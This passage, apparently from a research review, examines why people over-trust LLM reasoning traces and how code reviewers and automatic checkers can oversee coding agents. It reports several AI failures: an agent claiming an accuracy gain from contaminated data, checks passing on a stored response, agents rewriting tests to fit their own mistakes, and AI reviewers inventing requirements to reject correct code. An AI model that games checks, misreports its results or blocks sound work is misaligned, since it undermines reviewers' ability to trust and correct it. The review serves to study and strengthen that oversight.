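In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each of 125 people with a high-school education eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Acceptance of right and wrong answers was 75% and 54% with the model's full reasoning, 74% and 58% with a separate explanation arguing that the answer was correct,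 and 68% and 47% with one that argued both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In their data, however, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided explanation raised both. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of ten points or less, including the apparent advantage of arguing both sides, could easily be chance.

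The average also combines two very different reactions to the full reasoning. When people called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and the published rates imply that they caught only about one in six of the wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and caught more than three quarters of the wrong ones. People gave these ratings after their verdicts, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Even so, a reviewer who finds a trace helpful shouldn't take that as evidence that the result is right.

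Confidence can also rise a lot while accuracy barely changes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. After they saw the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. The diagrams of data analyses had a similar effect on confidence.

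### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether people judge reasoning better in another format. Fifty people saw GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats: a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote among several attempts, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems, and a general template applied to the case. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise.

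The most popular format was a plan followed by its execution, which is roughly how coding agents present their work. With that format, people picked out the faulty step 57% of the time and raised false alarms on 19% of the sound solutions, compared with 95% and 8% for plain step-by-step reasoning.

The evidence is thin for a finding that Lim and colleagues emphasise, that people liked the formats that caused the most false alarms. The published percentages fit 2 false alarms in 26 judgements for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for the series of smaller problems, which had the highest rate. People also found the faulty step 90% of the time with the series of smaller problems, so those who considered it good for catching mistakes were mostly right. The poor result for plans is harder to dismiss, although each person judged the same problem in all six formats and could have learned from one to the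 next.

The 95% also shows that people can check reasoning well when the problem is simple and the mistake, unlike the refund agent's, is written in one of the steps.

### What makes visible reasoning convincing?

Unearned trust could have several causes, which call for different remedies. If people mistake ease of reading for correctness, smoother prose will increase unearned trust. The link between enjoyment and overestimation fits this idea, and so does a result from *Graphionale* (2026), which compared written reasoning with reasoning drawn as a graph. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced over-trust among people who like effortful thinking, who also found the graphs less usable and less satisfying. On visual problems, however, the graphs made trust less accurate whether or not people liked effortful thinking, so a less pleasant display doesn't reliably make trust more accurate.

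If people instead treat visible effort as a sign of quality, more reasoning should persuade them more. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations did make people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Later experiments mostly found no such effect. Three lines of argument persuaded the hiring managers no more than one did, and full reasoning produced no more trust than a summary on the logic problems. In *ReTrace* (2025), some people even grew more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly check itself and hesitate, though most trusted the result more when they felt they understood how the model had reached it.

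A third possibility is anchoring, in which the first thing people see biases their later judgement towards it. Anchoring on the recommendation itself is unlikely in the hiring experiment, because participants had made their own decision before they saw it, but they could still have anchored on the early steps of the reasoning. If an agent begins by writing that it must exclude refunded orders, that frames the task, and every later step will seem to follow. The short reasoning in the hiring experiment was the first part of the long version, and the two had equal effects. That would fit a strong influence of early steps, but it would fit equally well if any reasoning at all reassures people.

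The data therefore suggest that neither length alone nor anchoring on the final answer is a complete explanation. They can't separate the effects of ease of reading, early steps, and the mere presence of reasoning. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary how smoothly a text of fixed length reads, or put the same error near the beginning for some people and near the end for others.

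### When explanations make checking cheap

Older research found more benefit from explanations, under certain conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Over-reliance meant accepting a wrong suggestion.

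In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the AI's path was highlighted on the maze. In smaller mazes, which were easier to solve unaided, the highlighting made no clear difference. A written list of the same moves, such as "left, up, right", didn't help at any size, because people had to trace each move themselves. When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

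Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance results from people's choices about effort and isn't inevitable. This fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, since the highlighted path makes checking easier and the bonus increases what people lose by missing an error. Checking a list of moves takes almost as much effort as solving the maze, which may be why reviewers so often leave a list of an agent's actions unread.

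*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which takes a long time to find but little time to check. Fok and Weld think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

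Fok and Weld support the claim with 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. They found no such benefit in the 21 where it didn't, and the other three were unclear. They sorted the studies themselves after the results were published, so the pattern may look tidier than it is. Still, their theory fits the later experiments well. People found planted errors in simple arithmetic, which they could check, but high-school graduates can't easily check a derivation from advanced physics.

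In another of their maze examples, an explanation is accurate but not sufficient. An AI must choose the nearest of three exits, and it draws a valid path to one of them. The drawing shows that the path works but not that the exit is the nearest. To check that, a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. The refund agent's trace is incomplete in the same way.

The success with mazes also depended on two favourable conditions. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error. The software also had to know where the walls were to change the path's colour at the right place. In programming, tests can show where code is wrong, but they don't catch silent defects.

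### From puzzles to code

Programmers have better ways to check an answer than most of these participants did. A developer can run the code, try another input or ask a colleague, while someone judging a physics problem beyond their ability has little except the explanation. These checks should limit the harm from persuasive reasoning, as long as developers use them. But many of the programmers who missed silent defects ran the wrong checks, and a trace that directs attention to what the agent considered could encourage that.

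The participants' models were also wrong unusually often. Half the answers to the logic and exam problems were wrong, so any increase in acceptance carried a large risk. If an agent gets 99 changes in 100 right, a display that makes people accept more of its changes will mostly keep them from rejecting correct ones. Fok and Weld argue that reliance is appropriate when the AI is more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. By this standard, a reviewer who approves the refund fix hasn't necessarily trusted the agent too much. The approval is harder to defend if the reviewer knew about partial refunds and the trace made the reviewer forget them.

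There is little direct evidence from code. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared explanation formats with 34 participants. They followed the AI's recommendation most often when it came with a moderate explanation, but the differences were too uncertain to count as an effect. Some participants gave agreement with the AI as a reason for their decision, but only when they had seen an explanation. The experiment on AI-written assertions is more informative, because incomplete comments raised programmers' confidence but not their accuracy.

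The rise in confidence is the finding most likely to carry over to code, since it has already appeared there. It is less certain that the lower scores with full reasoning will carry over, because they come from one experiment in which the model changed. A trace will probably also help with some questions in a review more than others. A reviewer can tell from the log whether the agent ran the tests, but not whether the old totals were really out of date.

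## What makes a reviewer check instead of watch?

To find out whether the old totals were really out of date, the reviewer at the online shop has to work out what one of them should be, but a trace doesn't require this. Other measures require people to take over the task for a while, look for planted errors, commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, or explain the work to someone else. Some of these greatly improved checking in the laboratory, but mostly in simulators and simple decision tasks. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), neither on-screen warnings nor prompts that make people think before accepting are backed by adequate evidence for coding agents.

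People often know they aren't checking, which is one reason to require an action instead of recommending it. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a student who deliberately skipped evaluating low-priority work and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

### Taking the task back for ten minutes

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation much like the one from 1993. People steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine handled the engine task. In one group, everyone did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed it back. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups never took over.

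All the groups missed most of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could take over detected significantly more failures. In the group where only poor monitors took over, some of the improvement could be luck, since people with unusually bad scores tend to do better next time. That can't explain the improvement in the group where everyone took over.

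The experiment doesn't show why manual work helped. It could have refreshed people's memory of what a failing engine looks like, or just reminded them to watch the gauges. If a reminder is enough, almost any interruption might work for code reviewers. But reviewers who need the knowledge would have to write code by hand in the same area they later review, for example by working on partial refunds before reviewing changes to them.

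Manual work adds a lot of time when the agent is fast. Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to direct an agent and review its change, and two hours to write the same change by hand. Writing one change in ten by hand then raises the time for ten changes from 200 minutes to 300. A company could reserve manual work for code where mistakes would do the most harm. Selecting the developers who need the practice would be harder, because an employer doesn't know which silent defects they have missed, whereas the researchers in the cockpit simulations knew about every engine failure. The evidence for handing control back to people comes from those simulations, and how well it applies to coding agents is unknown.

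### Letting people experience failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment that trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A program raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the program could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of the students got only this warning. For the other half, the program also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

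Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The program handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Because everyone got a warning, the experiment can't show whether warnings help, though this one clearly wasn't enough by itself.

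By the second missed fault, the two groups were almost equal, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. But a missed fault in the simulator soon became obvious, because readings such as oxygen or pressure went far out of range. A reviewer may learn nothing from a silent defect in code for months, so training would have to provide the experience of failure.

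The training also had a narrow effect, because people learned to distrust only the function that had failed them. The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The pattern was the same in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, where the training included wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. People then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the program reported no problem.

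Similarly, a developer who has seen an agent break the build (the process that turns code into a working program) may check builds carefully but still trust the agent's understanding of refunds. Training for reviewers should therefore include silent defects, such as a test that the agent rewrote to match its own mistake. These results also fit the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent automation bias, since training here greatly reduced one kind of error but had no visible effect on the other.

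Checking did not guarantee success either. On earlier faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had generally looked at far more of the relevant readings than those who followed it (89% against 49%). But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

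Training of this kind takes a few hours per person, which is a small amount of time if the effect lasts. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The coding experiment gives some reason to doubt that it lasts long, since programmers' extra care after a visible failure may have disappeared after a single success.

### Planting errors in everyday work

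Airports deal with this problem by repeating the lesson on the job. Software in some X-ray machines adds pictures of weapons to the images of real bags, then displays a message that the weapon was not real. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners prompt feedback and lets their employer measure how many they find.

Planting known errors would be valuable in code review even if it only measured how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a developer reviews 20 changes a day and one in 500 has a silent defect. In 100 working days, the developer will review about four defective changes, and nobody may ever discover the defects that get through. If a tool planted one error a day, the company would have 100 known errors over the same period, enough to estimate the share the developer catches to within about 10 percentage points. The company could also give extra practice to the developers who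 need it.

The closest study in programming is *To Tab or Not to Tab*, by Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026). They gave 55 first-year students a tool that suggested single lines of Java code as they typed. The students weren't told that it would sometimes suggest a line that clearly didn't fit, such as one that lowers a counter when the program needs to raise it. Students failed this "attention check" if they accepted the line unchanged.

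Students who accepted suggestions more often by pressing the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks, and the correlation was strong (0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). Much of this link is automatic, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every planted one. Students who took longer over suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, but this correlation was weak (−0.26). Students who failed more checks also did worse on the programming task, but only weakly so (−0.17). A student can accept a bad line, run the program, see that it gives the wrong answer and fix it. Hutchison and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a sign of possible misuse, not as a measure of how critically someone thinks.

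The study didn't test whether planted errors make people more careful. The students didn't know about the errors and got no feedback, which Hutchison and colleagues suggest adding in future work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands also used planted errors only to measure how often people refused them. So researchers have used planted errors with coding tools to measure attention, but haven't yet shown that the errors improve it.

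Planted errors would also be harder to manage in code than in X-ray images. Unlike a fictional gun, a planted bug can do harm if the reviewer misses it, so the tool would have to remove it before the code goes live. Someone also has to invent bugs that resemble an agent's real mistakes. If all the planted bugs are wrong signs and swapped variables, reviewers will get better at finding only those, just as the engineering students only learned to look for the failures they had met. Developers would also lose some time investigating planted bugs.

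Planted errors could give developers a reason to look for defects that mostly harm someone else. If missing a planted error leads to an awkward conversation that afternoon, checking becomes worthwhile for the developer as well as the company.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

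De Jong and colleagues (2025) proposed a gentler version, in which the AI gives only part of its explanation and leaves the person to work out the rest. An agent could similarly report that it changed two expected totals and ask the reviewer what the totals should be.

Deciding first gives people something to compare with the machine's answer, so a disagreement can prompt them to look again. But the model's reasoning can still sway them, as it did in the hiring experiment, where everyone had decided first. The action also has to involve the right kind of thinking. On the logic problems, people who had to press a button to reveal the answer still did worst, but they had already read the model's full reasoning by then.

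The tasks in this research are also much smaller than a code review. A person can decide whether to hire someone before seeing a recommendation, but a reviewer who had to write the whole change first wouldn't need the agent. One compromise is to let people edit an agent's steps, as some data-analysis tools do, though this didn't clearly reduce errors. Another is to ask the reviewer to commit to one small part of the answer.

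### One test before opening the trace

Suppose the shop's agent has just finished the refund fix. Before looking at the diff, the trace or the agent's summary, the reviewer rereads the original request and lists what the new report must do: stop counting refunded money as sales, leave other orders alone and put each order in the right month. The reviewer then picks the riskiest requirement, where a mistake is both plausible and serious. Here, that is the treatment of refunds.

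To test it, the reviewer has to invent some orders and write down what each should add to the month's sales. Each order needs a price and a refund amount, so a reviewer who has been thinking of orders as either refunded or not may realise that the refund can be smaller than the price.

| Test order | Price | Refund | Should add to sales | Agent's code adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
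| B | $200 | $10 | $190 | $0 |
| C | $50 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | | | $240 | $50 |

The test fails because the code reports 50 dollars instead of 240. The reviewer can now open the step-by-step view with a specific question about what happened to order B, which leads to the line that removes every order with a refund. The test also gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the two expected totals that the agent replaced, and a way to recalculate them.

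Only order B exposes the fault. A reviewer who tested only orders A and C would expect 50 dollars and get 50 dollars, and would probably trust the faulty code more. Reviewers should therefore choose test values that give different answers for different mistakes. The three orders would also expose code that ignored refunds altogether, like the code in the billing task of Dissanayake and colleagues, because the total would then be 450 dollars.

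A reviewer who writes the test before reading the agent's summary should be more likely to think of order B. In the summary, the agent describes the fix as excluding refunded orders, so a reviewer who reads it first would naturally check whether order A, which was refunded, disappears, and that test passes.

The reviewer may still not think of partial refunds, especially if they have never dealt with the shop's customers. The evidence for the routine is also indirect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nearly all the fixes came from people who had examined a particular risk, but participants chose their own checks, and better programmers probably chose better ones. A proper experiment would randomly assign reviewers to write a test either before or after they open the trace.

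The routine isn't worth the time for every change. Suppose writing the test takes 8 minutes, a missed defect takes 600 minutes to deal with, and the test catches a quarter of the defects that would otherwise get through. If one change in ten would otherwise ship with a defect, the test saves 0.1 × 0.25 × 600 = 15 minutes on average. If only one in 100 would, it saves 1.5 minutes. The break-even point is about one in 19, so a developer could sensibly write the test for the sales report and skip it for a button colour. The test also stays in the project and can catch the same mistake in later changes, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

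### Explaining the work to an auditor

A much stricter measure is to make people prove that they understand what the agent built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, where AI already writes most of the code. Independent experts would select and study a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models. They would then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for something like an oral exam of up to ninety minutes.

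The staff could use AI to find and display code during the meeting, but not to answer questions. For each important part of the work, at least one of them would have to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until someone could. Bodkin and colleagues oppose punishing individuals, because punishment would give people more reason to hide what they don't know.

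An invented case illustrates the method. A team's software runs many experiments, ranks the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The team fails the audit, even though every automated test had passed and a person had reviewed every change.

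In this case, the auditor found the problem only by asking a second, more specific question. The shop's developer might also explain the refund fix fluently until asked about a customer who got 10 dollars back. An audit can therefore help when the auditor thinks of a question that the reviewer missed.

Auditors could examine only a small sample of the work. If a fraction $f$ of all pieces would fail, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

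$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

At a 25% failure rate, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but at a 5% rate, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to learn that a company is losing its understanding of its own code, but a poor way to find any particular defect.

Nobody has tried the procedure yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. That might be reasonable for a system on which a whole company depends, but an ordinary team would need a much quicker version, such as a colleague asking three questions before a risky change goes live.

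The best support for the idea that accountability makes reviewers check is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. In the experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. If this holds for programmers, the possibility of an audit could make them read more carefully even when no audit takes place.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked at code reviews in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes without such signs. Agents may therefore be only part of the reason, unless developers often used AI without leaving a trace. The decline suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, which is a reason to do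 something, but it doesn't show that audits would help.

### Using the wait

Most of these measures take time from other work, but people already spend time waiting for agents. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about waits of up to several minutes. Ten of them said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces hard to read, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

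These people seem to watch more than the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025. A wait of a minute or two may leave too little time to start anything else. Even so, 11 of the 12 also switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media, which tended to hold their attention after the agent had finished.

Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that reads the agent's trace and code as they appear. It lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user, along with ideas worth exploring. In one example, a user asks for a website to plan a shared dinner, and Sidecar points out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The user can ask Sidecar questions and draft the next request there, but it can't change the agent's work.

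Sixteen people did one task with Sidecar and one without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. Half of them built small web applications and the other half made videos, so only eight were using a coding agent. On average, the agent's page was out of view for 35% of the waiting time without Sidecar and 13% with it. These are the typical (median) ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
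|---|---|---|
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The first three differences were statistically clear, but the last two could easily be due to chance. So the panel kept people occupied with their task but required much more mental work, and it didn't clearly improve the two things that matter most for oversight. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement. Six participants said Sidecar revealed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one used this to step in. But the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure whether the panel helped people find more of them.

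Checking is supposed to take some thought, so extra mental work isn't necessarily a drawback. Participants welcomed the time they spent thinking about their task but were less happy about the effort of interpreting Sidecar's suggestions, especially those that went too far ahead. Many also paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, and five said the panel's novelty was part of its appeal. Over weeks of use, people could learn to ignore it, as they do with approval prompts.

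A single line in such a panel that read "removes the whole order when a customer gets any money back" could be enough for the shop's reviewer. But a second language model generates the panel's list from the first model's work, so the line will appear only if the second model identifies that decision as worth mentioning.

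## Can an automatic checker tell reviewers where to look?

Sidecar is one example of a broader approach in which software or a second AI model reads an agent's work and flags the parts a person should review. A good checker can cut days of reading to a couple of hours, and the best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in public code. The approach is weakest when the checker misses a problem, because people have little reason to read what it doesn't flag.

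### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is carrying on as if all is well when there is no alarm. A reviewer complies with a checker by opening the steps it flags and relies on it by skipping the rest. In theory, false alarms should make people comply less, and missed problems should make them rely less.

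*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a button if the reading left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three heard a spoken alert from an aid whose mistakes the researchers controlled. Sensitivity in the table measures how well students told faults from normal readings, taking both hits and false alarms into account.

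| Aid | Trials the aid got right | Students' sensitivity | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Made no mistakes | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Missed 32 of 40 faults | 60% | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Gave 32 false alarms in 40 normal trials | 60% | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did clearly worse than students with no aid. That aid never missed a fault, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid even during the silent periods, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

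Other evidence also favours tolerating some false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while steering, and the results justified an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss. However, each group had at most eight students, and a spoken alert that interrupts steering is more disruptive than a mark beside a line of code.

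People also keep responding to some bad alarms. Students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment went along with about a third of the false ones. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to worthless warnings throughout, and found them hardest to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. A mistaken flag on a line of the diff may therefore mislead a reviewer more than the same flag in a separate list.

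In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that people tend to do worse with an aid than without it if it is right less than about 70% of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gives a similar threshold of about 75%, and notes that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it.

### A thousand steps with five errors

Suppose an agent's run has 1,000 steps, and five of them contain an error. A checker that catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound steps would flag four errors and about 50 sound steps. The reviewer would have about 54 flags to check, and the fifth error would be among the 946 or so unflagged steps.

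At two minutes per step, checking every step would take more than 33 hours, while checking only the flagged steps takes less than two. The earlier rule for when a check is worth making supports reading only the flagged steps. If a check finds half of the errors and a missed error adds 600 minutes of work, checking a flagged step saves about 22 minutes on average, while checking an unflagged step saves about 20 seconds, less than the two minutes it takes. Reading the unflagged steps would be worthwhile only if a missed error added more than about 63 hours of work.

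A reviewer who recognises half of the errors they look at will still find only two of the five, approve two, and never see the fifth. Flagging raises the share of faulty items the reviewer sees from 0.5% to about 7%, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, but a person who opens 13 flags to find one error may still start dismissing flags.

This gets worse as the agent improves. If the run had only one error in 1,000 steps, the same checker would still raise about 51 flags, on average fewer than one of them real. To keep the flags useful, the checker's false-alarm rate has to fall along with the agent's error rate. With five errors and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer would get 14 flags, 4 of them real.

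The 70% threshold doesn't help much in judging such a checker. This one is correct on 95% of the steps, but software that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.5% of them, because only 0.5% of steps contain a fault. In an experiment where half of the trials contain a fault, the same software would be correct on only 50%.

The students also saw after every trial whether they had responded correctly. A code reviewer usually discovers a false alarm within minutes but may never learn about a defect the checker missed. Experience therefore gives the reviewer plenty of reasons to distrust the checker's flags, but hardly any to doubt that unflagged code is correct.

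### Finding choices that the agent didn't mention

An error rate of 5% on sound steps may be optimistic for the problems that matter most, which often look like ordinary work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find consequential decisions that a user would want to confirm. It has three sets of 100 cases:

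- **SpecGAP** starts with software projects that have detailed requirements. The researchers deleted several conditions from each document, and the model has to find the behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap** leaves the document alone and changes five behaviours in the code so that they contradict it. The existing tests still pass.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision.

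SpecGAP deals with a problem similar to the one in the sales report. The request didn't mention partial refunds, but the code handled them in a particular way, and a good checker could flag that choice as one the shop might not have wanted.

Eight models did only moderately well at finding the right evidence in FeedbackTrace sessions. Given the raw record of a session, they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. The researchers also built software that groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and links related groups. Every model improved with this organised record, and the range rose to 37% to 61%.

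All of those cases contained a decision worth raising. To measure false alarms, the researchers gave three of the models 50 cases with such a decision and 50 without, for each set. These are the hit rates and false-alarm rates with the organised record:

| Model | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% and 22% | 86% and 58% | 94% and 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% and 20% | 88% and 22% | 58% and 30% |
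| GLM-5.3 | 80% and 16% | 76% and 12% | 54% and 16% |

Luna's 94% detection rate on FeedbackTrace is nearly useless because Luna also raised an alert in 84% of the sessions that didn't need one. GLM-5.3 was more selective. If one session in 20 contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 would give 27 justified and 152 unjustified alerts per 1,000 sessions when working from organised evidence. With the raw record, it would give 23 justified and 342 unjustified alerts, so organising the evidence helped considerably. These rates apply to whole projects or sessions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% per step in the example above. The scoring also checked only whether the model was right that a session needed an alert, so an alert counted as correct could have been about the wrong decision.

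Sun and colleagues traced the failures of the same three models. The relevant events were in the model's input in every FeedbackTrace failure and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the other two sets. Like the programmers who produced evidence of a defect and misread it, the models mostly misinterpreted events in their input, which more complete logs wouldn't fix.

The researchers also connected their review software to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, the agent added 80 examples to a classifier's training data and reported that accuracy had risen from 71.67% to 75%. Eight of those examples were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, so the comparison was unfair. With the review software, the agent traced where the examples came from, told the user and kept the original version. In another task, checks of an online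 service passed only because they reused a stored response, and the agent corrected its claim that the service worked.

An orderly trace can hide these kinds of problem. But there were only five cases, with one run in each condition, and they show only that an agent can disclose more. AgentMonBench doesn't measure whether people make better decisions when they receive the alerts.

### AI reviewers at work

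Many teams already use AI to review finished changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. A review with Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

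AI reviewers did worse when a bug wasn't visible in the changed lines, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where such bugs were more common. They also reviewed bug fixes less well than other changes, possibly because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. They sometimes trusted a misleading description of the change. All of this applies to the refund fix, which is a bug fix with a reassuring note and a defect that only someone who knows about partial refunds would understand.

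The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, since a comment about something else could be right or wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can accept faulty code and can also reject correct code by inventing requirements.

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark. Human reviewers originally caught half of these bugs and missed the other half. The calculation credits people with all of the first half and adds the 64.2% of the second half that the AI caught, so it assumes that people read just as carefully when they have an AI review. If they caught only half as many bugs as before, and their misses were unrelated to the AI's, the combined figure would be about 77%. If they stopped reading, the AI alone would catch 71.9%.

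In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, 47% of 377 respondents in the United States and Europe said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that human review can't keep up.

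An agent that reviews its own work can catch slips, as the Codex cases show. But if it assumed that order times were local when it wrote the weekday analysis, it may well assume the same when it reviews the analysis. An agent that catches 80% of errors overall could therefore miss nearly all the errors that come from a misunderstanding it has both when writing and when reviewing.

AI review hasn't clearly eased the load on human reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Teams with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit. Respondents also worried about relying on AI review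 too much.

### Does complacency move to the checker?

Much of the original evidence on complacency is about automatic checkers. In both the flight-simulator and the spacecraft experiments, the automation was meant to report malfunctions, and people often missed the ones it didn't report.

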